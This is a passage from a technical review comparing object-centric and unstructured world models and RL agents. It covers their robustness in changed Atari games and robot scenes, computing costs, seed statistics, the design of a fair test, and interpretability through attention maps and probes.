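DINO-WM did better with closer goals. When the goal was 25 steps away, its success rate was 56% on Button Press, compared with 80% for Slot-MPC, but at most 10% on the other tasks. When the goal was 50 steps away, its success rate on Button Press was half as high.

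Slot-MPC's clearest advantage is speed. On the Meta-World tasks, it took 0.42 seconds per planning step with gradient descent and 4.22 seconds with sampling, while DINO-WM, which also plans by sampling, took 144 seconds. Slot-MPC's latent has 4 × 128 = 512 numbers, compared with 196 × 384 = 75,264 for DINO-WM. The smaller latent probably explains much of the gap between the two sampling planners, but they may also have tried different numbers of action sequences.

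### Slots in place of image patches

DINO-WM is a much stronger baseline when the recordings suit it. On PushT, the block-pushing task, it reached goals at most 25 steps away in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for a DreamerV3 world model trained on the same recordings without rewards.

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) used this task for a more controlled test of slots. It started from the same frozen DINOv2 features as DINO-WM, replaced the patches with slots and then changed the predictor in two stages.

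| World model | Success on PushT |
|---|---|
| DINO-WM, patches | 91.3% |
| Same predictor, slots | 60.7% |
| New predictor, slots | 76.0% |
| New predictor trained with a hidden slot (C-JEPA) | 88.7% |

The original predictor works forward from past frames, while the new one fills in all the missing slots at once. In the last version, training also hides one object's slots after the first frame, so the model must predict that object's movement from the other objects. The first frame's slot stays visible to show which object is hidden.

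Slots thus lowered the score by 31 points when Nam and colleagues put them into a predictor designed for patches, but by less than 3 points after they adapted the predictor and its training. Even that small gap may not be due to slots, because DINO-WM dropped to 88.0% with another version of the DINOv2 network.

C-JEPA planned 50 episodes in 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 seconds for DINO-WM, using a latent about 1% of the size. But its slots came from VideoSAUR, which Nazirjonov and colleagues found to separate objects poorly on PushT. Planning is faster because the latent has only a few short vectors, whether or not a person can recognize an object in each one.

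## Changed games and changed robot scenes

So far, most agents have been trained and tested on similar scenes. Supporters of object structure expect it to help most when the scene changes. A test can change the number of objects, their appearance, or the rules and layout of the environment, and structure helps more with some of these changes than with others.

### Object lists read from game memory

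A slot agent that fails in a changed game may have misidentified the objects in the image, or it may have identified them all correctly and still chosen bad actions. Reading the objects from the game's memory rules out the first explanation. An Atari console keeps its working state in 128 bytes of memory, and Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out which bytes determine each object's position. Their tool, *OCAtari*, converts the memory into a list of objects with their category, position, size and colour.

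They checked the lists against a slower method that finds objects in the image by colour. The two methods agreed with an average F1 score of 94 across seven games. F1 penalizes both missed and spurious objects and reaches 100 when the lists are identical. SPOC, the better of two learned object finders, scored 77.

PPO agents that received only the coordinates of moving objects did at least as well on eight games as PPO agents that received pixels. But the object lists include only fairly small things that the player can interact with, so they leave out the walls of a maze. Delfosse and colleagues warn that this may cause trouble in games such as Ms. Pac-Man, as it did for OC-STORM's outlines.

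### Absolute and relative positions

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* uses these lists to test how well agents handle changes not seen in training. It compares five PPO agents without world models on 13 games, with 40 million frames of training and five seeds each. One agent processes pixels with a convolutional network. The other four receive each object's category, position and velocity, and differ in their network (an MLP or a transformer) and their coordinates.

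Absolute coordinates are measured from a corner of the screen. Relative coordinates are measured from an anchor, usually the object that the player controls:

$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad \Delta v_i = v_i - v_{\text{anchor}}$$

Here $p_i$ and $v_i$ are the position and velocity of object $i$. The researchers call the transformer with relative coordinates ORBiT.

The choice between absolute and relative coordinates matters when the picture shifts, as an example with invented numbers shows. In Asterix, the player collects items such as cauldrons. Suppose the player usually stands at $x = 40$ during training, and an agent with absolute coordinates learns to move right whenever the cauldron's $x$ is above 40. This works with the cauldron at 45. If the whole picture then moves 12 pixels to the left, the player is at 28 and the cauldron at 33. The cauldron is still 5 pixels to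 the player's right, but the agent moves left because 33 is below 40. An agent with relative coordinates receives $45 - 40 = 5$ before the shift and $33 - 28 = 5$ after it, so it moves right both times. The first agent could also have learned to subtract one position from the other, but its training didn't require it to.

The first column of scores below gives the interquartile mean of the human-normalized score in the original games, where 1 is human level. The other columns show how much of its score each agent kept when the picture shifted, when the object list came in random order, and when the game itself changed.

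| Agent | Original score | Kept after shift | Kept after reordering | Kept in changed games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, transformer (ORBiT) | 1.10 | 99% | about 100% | 96% |
| Relative, MLP | 0.77 | 95% | 7–15% | 93% |
| Absolute, transformer | 0.54 | 50% | about 100% | 70% |
| Absolute, MLP | 0.62 | 56% | 7–15% | 38% |
| Pixels | 0.69 | 12% | does not apply | 93% |

Even with perfect knowledge of the objects, both agents that used absolute coordinates scored below the pixel agent in the original games and kept a smaller share of their score in the changed ones.

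Object-centric agents have their clearest advantage in the shift test, but the relative agents are guaranteed to pass it because subtracting the anchor's position cancels any shift. The pixel agent's 88% loss may also be avoidable. Researchers often shift training images at random to make agents less sensitive to position, but the comparison doesn't include a pixel agent trained that way.

ORBiT's lead in the original games is also uneven. By mean score, it beats the pixel agent in four games, ties in one and trails in eight, though some gaps are small. It scores 213,542 in Asterix, where the pixel agent scores 2,800, but only 2,449 in Ms. Pac-Man, where the pixel agent scores 3,907.

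Relative coordinates discard the anchor's place on the screen, which may be why ORBiT scores 13 in Pong while the same transformer with absolute coordinates scores 18. A person also has to choose the anchor. In Tag, a simple game in which the agent chases a moving target among distractors, ORBiT made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as anchor but only 0.7 with a distractor and 1.4 with a fixed landmark. The transformer with absolute coordinates made 1.8.

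### Changed rules and layouts

The changed games come from HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. The researchers tested one modification in each of ten games, and the table gives mean scores before and after the change for five of the games.

| Game and change | ORBiT | Relative, MLP | Absolute, transformer | Absolute, MLP | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent hidden | 13 → 14 | 18 → 18 | 18 → −20 | 18 → −19 | 17 → 17 |
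| Freeway, cars stopped | 32 → 32 | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 | 32 → 32 |
| Breakout, gravity added | 330 → 277 | 193 → 213 | 323 → 273 | 131 → 155 | 205 → 185 |
| Frostbite, ice floes moved | 261 → 215 | 288 → 168 | 258 → 118 | 516 → 32 | 285 → 46 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, level 2 | 2,449 → 214 | 3,643 → 241 | 217 → 413 | 2,399 → 128 | 3,907 → 466 |

Both absolute agents nearly stop scoring in Freeway when the cars are stopped, although this should, if anything, make the road easier to cross. Their scores also collapse in Pong when the opponent disappears, which suggests they had learned to react to the opponent's paddle as well as the ball. The relative agents' scores don't collapse, but this can't be because shifts cancel out in relative coordinates, since neither change shifts anything on the screen.

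Frostbite is the only game in the table where using relative object lists instead of pixels clearly helps an agent keep its score. ORBiT keeps 82% of its score there, while the pixel agent keeps 16%. In Ms. Pac-Man, every agent that had learned the original game loses around 90% or more of its score. The lack of walls in the object lists can't be the whole reason, because the pixel agent sees the walls and fails too.

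An earlier HackAtari study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), tested PPO agents that received objects as masks, image planes or lists. Object inputs made these agents more robust mainly to visual changes. When the game's dynamics changed, the agents still relied on shortcuts that no longer worked.

The Atari evidence therefore gives little reason to prefer object-centric representations when rules or layouts change. Using relative coordinates instead of lists of absolute ones recovered most of the lost robustness, but made the agents only about as robust as the pixel agent.

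### New colours and backgrounds for a robot arm

Robots have to find the objects themselves. In *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) compared SAVi, the slot encoder that SOLD also uses, with DINO and R3M, two frozen encoders that each summarize the image in one vector. DINO was trained on general images and R3M on videos of people handling objects. A transformer took each encoder's output and learned to imitate 2,000 expert demonstrations per task.

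The policy learns by imitation, without reward or trial and error, so the study tests the encoder and can't show whether slots help an agent discover good behavior.

The simulated arm has to push a red cube to a target, lift it to a set position or place it in a bin. The table gives success rates from three rounds of 100 attempts.

| Scene | Push, DINO | Push, R3M | Push, SAVi | Lift, SAVi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
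| As in training | 0 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| New distractor colours | 0 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| New background colours | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| New distractor sizes | 0 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On the pushing task, SAVi's clear advantage is in scenes with new distractor colours, where it loses 14 points and R3M loses 62. One would expect this if the policy has learned to ignore slots that don't hold the red cube. With new backgrounds, R3M loses more than SAVi but still scores higher. With new distractor sizes, the two lose about the same, 13 points for SAVi and 12 for R3M, although Chapin and colleagues describe SAVi's losses as smaller throughout.

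Only SAVi succeeded at lifting, and all three encoders failed completely at placing the cube in the bin. But the comparison was uneven, because SAVi had trained on images from these tasks and passed several vectors to the transformer instead of one. DINO scored zero even on the simplest task, which suggests that a single DINO vector was a poor input for this policy, so its scores are weak evidence about unstructured latents in general.

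Two further studies from the same group included stronger unstructured encoders, which output a grid of image features. Both again used frozen encoders and imitation learning. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025) tested a real arm on five tasks, with ten attempts per task. The best slot encoder succeeded in 35 of the 50 attempts (70%), compared with 25 (50%) for the best grid encoder.

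Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, came closer to isolating the effect of slots. One of their slot encoders, DINOSAUR\*, groups DINOv2 features into ten slots, while one of the alternatives passes 196 DINOv2 features directly to the same kind of transformer policy. On a real robot arm, DINOSAUR\* reached 48%, which they report as a 20% improvement over the DINOv2 policy. Pretrained features alone can't explain this gain, although Nazirjonov and colleagues had credited them with most of the robustness in their planning tests.

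Further pretraining on robot videos raised the slot encoder's score to 56%, which only matched ResNet-50, an older convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs. A version that cut objects out with a segmentation model failed to learn useful policies. Its vectors described each object's appearance without its location, and its masks flickered from frame to frame.

### FIOC-WM on new colours and combinations

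FIOC-WM, introduced in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learns from rewards and has a world model. It extracts slots from pretrained image features and divides each slot's state into a constant part, such as colour and shape, and a changing part, such as position and velocity. The model then predicts the changing part $d^i$ of object $i$ from the object itself and from whatever currently affects it:

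$$d^i_{t+1} = f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t, c^i, a_t) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t, d^j_t, c^j)$$

Here $c^i$ is the constant part, $a_t$ is the action, and $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ is the set of objects interacting with object $i$ at time $t$. The equation omits random noise terms. For a cube lying alone on a table, this set is empty, so adding a new cube elsewhere shouldn't change the first cube's predicted motion.

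The policy has two levels. The upper level chooses which two things should interact next, such as the arm and a kettle, and the lower level produces the movements.

The researchers compared FIOC-WM with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and EIT, a model-free agent that uses object vectors. The table gives their success rates after a change. The Fetch agents received no further training, while the agents in the Kitchen, i-Gibson and Libero tests received a shorter second round.

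| Test | FIOC-WM | EIT | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, new colours | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| i-Gibson, new colour and size | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Libero, new attributes | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Libero, new set of seven objects instead of five | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Fetch, pushing and switching combined | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Kitchen, familiar steps in a new sequence | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

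The researchers write that FIOC-WM outperforms the baselines in all generalization tasks, but TD-MPC2 scores highest when only the colours change in Fetch. On Libero, FIOC-WM led DreamerV3 by 16 points on both original tasks, by 17 with new attributes and by 12 with the new set of objects. Much of its lead therefore existed before anything changed, and its success didn't hold up clearly better than DreamerV3's under change. The combined Fetch task is stronger evidence for generalization, because the two agents had performed about equally on pushing and switching separately.

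On every task in the table, FIOC-WM's world model learned from 2,000 episodes recorded by trained policies from DreamerV3, one of the methods it was compared with. When an ablation on Libero replaced these with recordings of random actions, FIOC-WM's success rate fell from 0.81 to 0.64 on an original task and from 0.70 to 0.48 on the new set of objects, slightly below DreamerV3 on the first and well below it on the second. Removing the upper level of the policy reduced the two rates to 0.58 and 0.42. FIOC-WM's advantage on Libero therefore depends on good recordings and a hierarchical policy as well as on its object-centric structure.

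The evidence modestly favours structure when appearance changes. Slots help most when the changed objects are distractors that the policy can ignore. In the 2D tasks of Yoon and colleagues, where colour helped to identify the target, the SLATE agent's success rate fell by about a third on new colours. DLPWM and DreamerV3 both predicted unseen combinations of shape and colour well, so an unstructured model can sometimes handle a new appearance too.

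### More objects than in training

The same researchers trained the four agents in Fetch with three objects and tested them with six and eight, keeping FIOC-WM's world model fixed.

| Objects | FIOC-WM | EIT | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, as in training | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The interpretability tax relative to the better unstructured agent is 4 points with three objects, as in training, but −19 with six and −17 with eight, meaning the object-centric agent does better with more objects. A comparison limited to the training conditions would have missed this advantage. EIT keeps most of it without a world model, so the advantage probably comes largely from a policy that treats every object the same way.

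Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, tested a harder version of this problem. Their agent learns from fixed recordings and must move cubes into the arrangement shown in a goal image. It receives no positive reward for partial progress. Like DLPWM, it represents the scene as particles. A separate network, the subgoal generator, breaks the task into shorter ones:

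1. The generator proposes 256 intermediate scenes, each at most 50 steps ahead.
2. The agent's value function discards those that seem too far away to reach.
3. The agent picks the remaining scene closest to the final goal, works towards it for 25 steps and then repeats the process.

The proposed scenes tend to move one cube at a time. When the agent received true states instead of images, the proposed scenes changed 1.36 of the three cubes on average. An object-based generator trained by weighted regression changed 2.96, apparently because it averaged over several possible futures.

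The table gives success rates in per cent over four seeds. IQL and HIQL are offline agents that encode the scene as one vector, and HIQL also sets its own subgoals.

| Task | Objects and subgoals | Objects only | HIQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes, true state | 82.5 | 51.5 | 48.3 | 34.3 |
| Three cubes, images | 64.3 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drawer, window, button and cube, images | 61.5 | 53.0 | 8.3 | 17.5 |

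When given the true state, HIQL nearly matches the object-based agent without subgoals, but it never succeeds on the cubes when given images. Much of its difficulty is therefore in extracting usable positions from an unstructured image latent, rather than in planning for three cubes.

Haramati and colleagues then changed the number of cubes without retraining. All the colours had appeared in training.

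| Cubes in the test | 1 | 2 | 3, as in training | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and subgoals, true state | 97.0 | 94.0 | 82.5 | 65.3 | 49.0 | 25.7 |
| Objects and subgoals, images | 94.5 | 77.0 | 64.3 | 38.3 | 19.3 | 9.5 |
| Objects only, images | 91.5 | 47.8 | 25.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The agent can handle more cubes, but its success rate falls faster than the added cubes alone would explain. If every cube had the same independent chance of ending up in place, a 64.3% success rate with three cubes would imply $0.643^2 \approx 41\%$ with six, but the actual rate is 9.5%. When the agent is given the true state, the same calculation predicts 68% and the actual rate is 25.7%, so imperfect vision isn't the only cause.

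In a second task, the agent pushes Tetris-like blocks onto their goal positions. After training on three blocks, it covered 61% of the goal area with two or three blocks, 21% with seven, and only 8% with one. The object-based agent without subgoals also failed with one block. An agent that can take any number of objects as input evidently won't always perform well with every number, even when the task looks easier.

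This test of changed numbers included only object-based agents, so it can't show an advantage over unstructured ones. The same is true of Tag, where ORBiT trained with five distractors and caught the target equally often with none or with ten. The Fetch test compared the two kinds of agent directly, and its results favour structure more clearly than those of any test of appearance or rules. The 2D results of Yoon and colleagues partly agree, since SLATE performed well with extra objects on the comparison tasks but had no advantage over the CNN on the simpler ones.

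The latent representation also needs enough particles or slots for the additional objects. Haramati and colleagues raised the number of particles per image from 20 to as many as 30 for the larger scenes. Slot encoders usually keep the number of slots used in training, and in the 2026 robot study by Chapin and colleagues, heavy clutter caused separate objects to merge into one slot.

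## What the comparisons hold equal

A difference in score between two agents reflects their latent states only if the agents had similar data, computing time, tuning and test tasks. None of the experiments matched all four. The table lists what the papers report about five object-centric agents, starting with the PPO agent of Yoon and colleagues.

| | PPO with frozen slots | SOLD | STICA | OC-STORM | ObjectZero |
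|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds per task | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 on Atari, 3 on Hollow Knight | 3 |
| Parameters | vary by encoder | 12M | 35M | not given | not given |
| Pretraining images from the task | 1M, not counted | about 1M, counted in the learning curves | none | none | 1M or 300,000, not counted |
| Human labels | none | none | none | 6 frames per Atari game, 12 per boss | none |
| Training time | plotted in hours | not given (one A100) | about 5 days (one A100) | 6.3 hours with three objects (one RTX 3090) | not given |
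| Main unstructured baselines | CNN, tuned for each task | DreamerV3 at 12M, TD-MPC2 at 5M | DreamerV3 at 50M, TD-MPC2 at 5M | lighter reruns of STORM and DreamerV3 | EfficientZero V2 with default settings, DreamerV3 |

### Pretraining images and outlines

Only Mosbach and colleagues add pretraining images to the sample count. This is the fairest treatment of samples in the table, but it leaves out computing time. SAVi is trained for 400,000 updates before SOLD takes its first useful action. However, Reach-Relative and Reach-Groups reuse the encoders from the two basic Reach tasks, so someone training on several similar tasks would need to pretrain only once.

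A million random frames are easy to collect in a simulator, but a real robot that records ten frames per second would have to move for about 28 hours to collect them. An unstructured agent could also learn from those frames, but most of the comparisons don't train it on them. The best control would be to pretrain DreamerV3's whole world model on the random frames, since a pretrained encoder alone didn't help it in the ROCA experiments.

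OC-STORM needs few labels, about 156 outlined frames for the 26 Atari games and 72 for the six bosses. But a person also sets the number of objects, between two and four in these games, and STORM receives neither the outlines nor the object count. A fairer baseline would use the same outlines differently, for instance as masks that give small objects more weight in the image loss, as in the Pong repair experiment. OC-STORM also relies on Cutie, which was pretrained on natural images.

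### Parameters and computing time

SOLD and its DreamerV3 baseline both have 12 million parameters, but they may still need different amounts of computing time because a slot model applies the same weights to every slot. With eight slots, it runs each layer on eight vectors per frame.

Twelve million parameters is also the smallest of DreamerV3's six standard sizes. Hafner and colleagues found that this size did as well as the 200-million version on two sets of control tasks, but that larger models did better on a survival game and a 3D navigation task. If SOLD's odd-one-out tasks are more like the game and the navigation task, matching the parameter counts put DreamerV3 at a disadvantage.

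SOLD's ablation has the opposite imbalance, since the version without slots has about 60 million parameters, five times as many as SOLD or the DreamerV3 baseline. Its poor results therefore can't be due to too few parameters. They may be partly due to poor tuning, because Mosbach and colleagues doubled the width of its networks but describe no separate search for good settings.

*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* gives the most detailed costs. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, training on one Atari game takes 3.67 hours with STORM and 6.27 hours with OC-STORM and three objects, which is 71% longer. The reported speeds show where the extra time goes:

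| Part of training | STORM | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Playing 100,000 steps | 114 per second, 0.2 hours | 28 per second, 1.0 hours |
| Training for 100,000 updates | 8.1 per second, 3.4 hours | 5.3 per second, 5.2 hours |

Running Cutie accounts for most of the increase in playing time, but training a world model with more latents adds even more time. On a faster graphics card, one training step took 180 milliseconds with two objects and 332 with ten, mostly because imagination became slower.

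ObjectZero's computation grows faster in principle, because its graph networks compute a message for every ordered pair of slots, or $K(K-1)$ messages for $K$ slots. Five slots require 20 messages, and twenty require 380. The dynamics network repeats this for every action that the tree search simulates. Vakhitov and colleagues warn that this quadratic growth could slow training considerably in scenes with many objects, but they report no training times.

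STICA's five-day training time is hard to compare with that of other agents. TWM, the agent it is based on, needs about 0.4 days per Atari100k game, but on a different graphics card and different tasks. The slots can't account for all of the difference, because STICA also uses separate ten-layer transformers for its policy and value estimates, where DreamerV3 uses three-layer MLPs.

### Which DreamerV3?

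The papers on SOLD, STICA, OC-STORM and ObjectZero all compare their agents with "DreamerV3", but they run different versions of it. Besides size, the main setting is the training ratio, the number of stored time steps the agent trains on for each new one it collects. DreamerV3 normally trains on 16 sequences of 64 steps at once, so

$$\text{updates per decision} = \frac{\text{training ratio}}{16 \times 64}$$

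A ratio of 128 gives one update every eight decisions, and a ratio of 512 gives one every two.

| Experiment | DreamerV3's size | Training ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, Atari100k | 200M | 128 |
| Developers, control from images | 12M | 512 |
| SOLD | 12M | not given |
| STICA | 50M | not given |
| ObjectZero | "medium" preset | 128 |
| OC-STORM | lighter rerun | probably 1,024 |

The ratio of 128 in the ObjectZero experiments matches the developers' setting for Atari but is a quarter of their setting for image-based control tasks, which are closer to reaching and lifting with a robot. Hafner and colleagues found that higher ratios reliably improved performance, so this baseline was probably weaker than it could have been. This does not affect ObjectZero's parity with EfficientZero V2.

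The agents also received different amounts of tuning. Vakhitov and colleagues searched for good settings for the model-free slot agents but ran EfficientZero V2 with its defaults, and ObjectZero with the same defaults apart from two adjustments. Yoon and colleagues tuned every agent for each task, choosing between two training lengths, five levels of exploration and, for agents with a transformer, two depths. They could therefore choose from up to 20 combinations for a slot agent and 10 for the CNN, which gives slots a small advantage.

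OC-STORM's is the only one of these papers that reports DreamerV3 scores on a benchmark its developers also used, so it offers the only direct check. The rerun falls well short of the published result:

| DreamerV3 on Atari100k | Mean | Median | Mean without Up N Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 128.2% | 48.7% | 116% |
| Rerun | 106.6% | 33.2% | 109% |
| Rerun with object vectors | 119.4% | 42.6% | 122% |

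The published mean is slightly above the 125% that other papers quote. DreamerV3 with object vectors has a lower mean than DreamerV3 as published, but it has the highest mean if Up N Down is excluded. In that driving game, the published agent scored 49,456 and the rerun 5,009, which accounts for 15 of the 21.6 points between their means.

Model size and training ratio probably explain part of the remaining difference. The published agent had 200 million parameters, while Zhang and colleagues used a lighter configuration. Their settings specify one update per decision on 32 sequences of 32 steps, a training ratio of 1,024. If the DreamerV3 rerun also used these settings, it was smaller but trained eight times as much on each frame. This would fit its mixed results: it scored higher than the published agent in Breakout (39 vs. 11) and Pong (8 vs. −5) but much lower in Frostbite (272 vs. 3,914).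 But nobody varied size and ratio separately, and the rerun also used different game settings, such as a signal when the player loses a life.

### What two to five seeds can establish

A seed fixes the random choices in one training run. Agents trained with different seeds can learn very different policies, so the number of runs matters more than the number of test episodes per run.

On the odd-one-out version of Pick, SOLD succeeded in 56.4% of episodes and DreamerV3 in 33.9%, with standard deviations of 25 and 36 over three seeds each. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

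$$22.5 \pm 2.92\sqrt{\frac{25^2}{3}+\frac{36^2}{3}} = 22.5 \pm 74$$

or from −51 to 96 points. The factor would be 1.96 with many runs, but it is 2.92 here because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The result is compatible with a large advantage for either agent. Even the interval is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes bell-shaped scores, whereas these runs seem to have either learned the task or mostly failed. Listing each run's score would be more informative than a mean and standard deviation.

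Three seeds are enough when the gap is large and the runs agree. The same calculation for SOLD's other main comparisons with DreamerV3 gives the results below, where positive numbers favour SOLD. The intervals are rough because the paper rounds the standard deviations to whole points.

| Task | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, odd one out | 77.2 | 63 to 92 |
| Push, odd one out | 10.6 | −1 to 22 |
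| Pick, odd one out | 22.5 | −51 to 96 |
| Push, fixed colour | −14.3 | −18 to −10 |
| Pick, fixed colour | −10.9 | −28 to 6 |

SOLD's advantage on odd-one-out Reach and its disadvantage on fixed-colour Push are well established, but its runs varied too much to establish that interpretability lowers performance by 10.9 points on fixed-colour Pick.

Each agent would need about 30 seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 22.5 points with spreads like those on odd-one-out Pick. The 95% interval for a single agent's mean extends about 9 standard deviations each way with two seeds, 2.5 with three and 1.2 with five. The DLPWM experiments used two seeds, so their reward curves can show little more than a consistent failure to lift the cube.

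Testing on many tasks can partly make up for running few seeds. Adding object vectors to STORM raised the score in 18 Atari games and lowered it in 7. If the vectors made no difference, and a higher or lower score was equally likely in each game, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the vectors help in more games than they hurt, but it doesn't show how much they help in any one game.

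### Who chose the tasks

Mosbach and colleagues designed all eight tasks on which they compared SOLD with other agents. They also ran SOLD on four tasks from public benchmarks, but without comparing it with other agents. Yoon and colleagues also built their own benchmark. Its simple 2D scenes were a sensible way to separate the value of slots from the difficulty of finding objects, but the scores therefore measure how slots perform under favourable conditions. ROCA, STICA, ObjectZero and COMET all reuse some of these tasks, so one team's choices in 2023 affect much of the later evidence.

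Selecting tasks from an existing benchmark also leaves room for choice. Besides the two comparison tasks, which might have suited STICA, Nishimoto and Matsubara left out Safety Gym's pushing tasks and its four-legged robot, which need 10 to 100 times more steps. The effect of leaving out the robot is harder to judge, but object structure should help least with tasks like controlling a single body with many joints.

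OC-STORM's Atari results are the least exposed to this problem, because the 26 games were a standard set long before anyone tested object vectors on them. For Hollow Knight, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues wrote the interface, chose the bosses and the character's equipment, and designed the reward. They compared OC-STORM mainly with STORM under the same conditions, so the difference between the two is meaningful, but there is no outside result to check it against. They also ran one earlier model-free agent on a single boss, a comparison they describe as not strictly fair.

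DreamerV3's developers chose their benchmarks too, but they used established ones and kept most settings fixed across them. Developers of slot agents usually adjust them for their test tasks, for example by setting the number of slots. Running DreamerV3 unchanged on those tasks is therefore convenient, but it can favor the slot agent.

### A fair test

A fair test would keep one agent and change only its latent state. It could compare four versions:

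1. Slots from ordinary slot attention.
2. The same number of vectors from the same network, with the softmax running over image locations instead of slots. The vectors would no longer compete for parts of the image.
3. A grid of image regions, with a tag for each region's location.
4. A single vector with as many numbers as all the slots together.

The second version is the most useful control because it has exactly as many parameters and vectors as the first. Its vectors might still specialize in objects, so researchers would have to measure how well each version separates objects. If the first two versions scored equally but only one separated objects, readable slots would neither lower the agent's score nor be the reason for its success.

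All four encoders should be pretrained on the same images, and the sample count should include those images. The encoders should either all stay frozen or all keep learning. The main comparison would use similar parameter counts. A second would give every version the same number of hours on the same hardware, so that a faster single-vector model could use the time it saves for a larger network or more updates.

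The policy network needs more care because no single network suits every latent. Yoon and colleagues found that slots needed a transformer on comparison tasks, but Zhang and colleagues found that an MLP worked better with object vectors in a fixed order. When those vectors were the only input in Pong, an attention-based policy learned to return the ball as quickly as the MLP but took longer to learn to score. A fair test would therefore run each version with both kinds of policy network and report every combination. It would also give each combination the same number of tuning attempts, on seeds excluded from the final result.

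The researchers should settle on a list of tasks before training anything. The list should include both relational and non-relational tasks, some from a benchmark with published DreamerV3 scores. OC-STORM's comparison with STORM comes closest to this design, since OC-STORM adds object vectors to an otherwise unchanged agent, but the comparison doesn't match labels, input resolution or computing time.

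The computing time required is one likely reason nobody has run such a test. Four latents, two policy networks, eight tasks and ten seeds make 640 training runs, before any tuning. On one graphics card, these would take about 167 days at OC-STORM's 6.27 hours per run, or almost nine years at STICA's five days per run.

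## Interpretability and adoption

A lower score counts as an interpretability tax only if the agent is easier to understand. The evidence that slot agents are easier to understand is mostly attention maps, which show how much weight the policy network gives each object.

### Attention maps in SOLD and STICA

Mosbach and colleagues show SOLD's attention in one episode of Push with a fixed target colour. SOLD's actor has four attention layers, so the weights in one layer don't show how much each slot contributed overall. The team used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the layers together:

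$$R = \bar A_4\,\bar A_3\,\bar A_2\,\bar A_1, \qquad \bar A_\ell = \tfrac12\,(A_\ell + I)$$

Here $A_\ell$ holds the attention weights of layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each vector that skips the attention step. One row of $R$ gives each slot's share in the actor's output. In the map, most of the weight falls on the robot and the green cube it has to push, and little falls on the other cubes.

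This is an easy case, because the target always looks the same and the actor can ignore the distractors. On the odd-one-out tasks, where SOLD has its largest leads, the agent must compare the distractors to find which object differs. Rollout gives only one total per slot, so it couldn't distinguish a cube the actor is about to push from a cube that helped identify the target. It also leaves out what the network does with the information after mixing it, so a slot can have a large weight without affecting the action.

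Nishimoto and Matsubara averaged STICA's attention weights across layers. The value network attends almost exclusively to the green button or cylinder, while the policy network also gives some weight to other objects. Without the relevance scores, both networks attend to many objects, and the policy network even attends to the horizon. Without the background vector, attention spreads across the whole scene. Removing either component also lowered the return, so more focused attention coincided with better performance in this ablation.

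STICA's relevance scores directly scale the attention weights, so its map partly reflects a restriction built into the network. This makes the map somewhat more trustworthy than SOLD's. But COMET uses the same mechanism, and its scores failed to identify the agent and the target in a task that COMET had learned well.

The maps show where the networks attend but not why they choose an action, because neither team tested whether changing a slot changes the decision in the way the maps suggest. Both policies take a set of slots as input, so such a test would be fairly simple. A researcher could delete a distractor's slot and check that the action stays the same, then replace the target's slot with one showing the target elsewhere and check that the robot goes there.

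### Reading unstructured latents after training

If people can read information from an unstructured latent after training, they have less reason to accept a lower score from a slot-based model. Researchers usually do this by probing. They freeze the trained model and train a small separate network, the probe, to predict a property such as a ball's position from the latent.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two Atari world models without object latents, on 10,000 frames per game. The true positions came from the game's memory. For Breakout, the table gives the $R^2$ of the best linear probes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

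| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can already read the paddle and the score from the pixels, so only the ball columns are of much use for judging the world models. The ball's horizontal position is fairly readable in both models, but its vertical position is much less so. In Pong, which has a simpler scene, both models reach at least 0.95 for the ball.

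Zhang also intervened on IRIS, while the SOLD and STICA papers did not intervene on their agents. In one test, Zhang pushed the hidden state along the direction that the probe associates with the ball or paddle. Larger pushes changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. But a large push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. It also doesn't report whether the predicted ball moved the right way. In a second test, Zhang replaced each of the 16 image tokens in turn. Replacing the token that covers the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. Both tests measured effects on next-frame predictions, not on the policy's choice of action.

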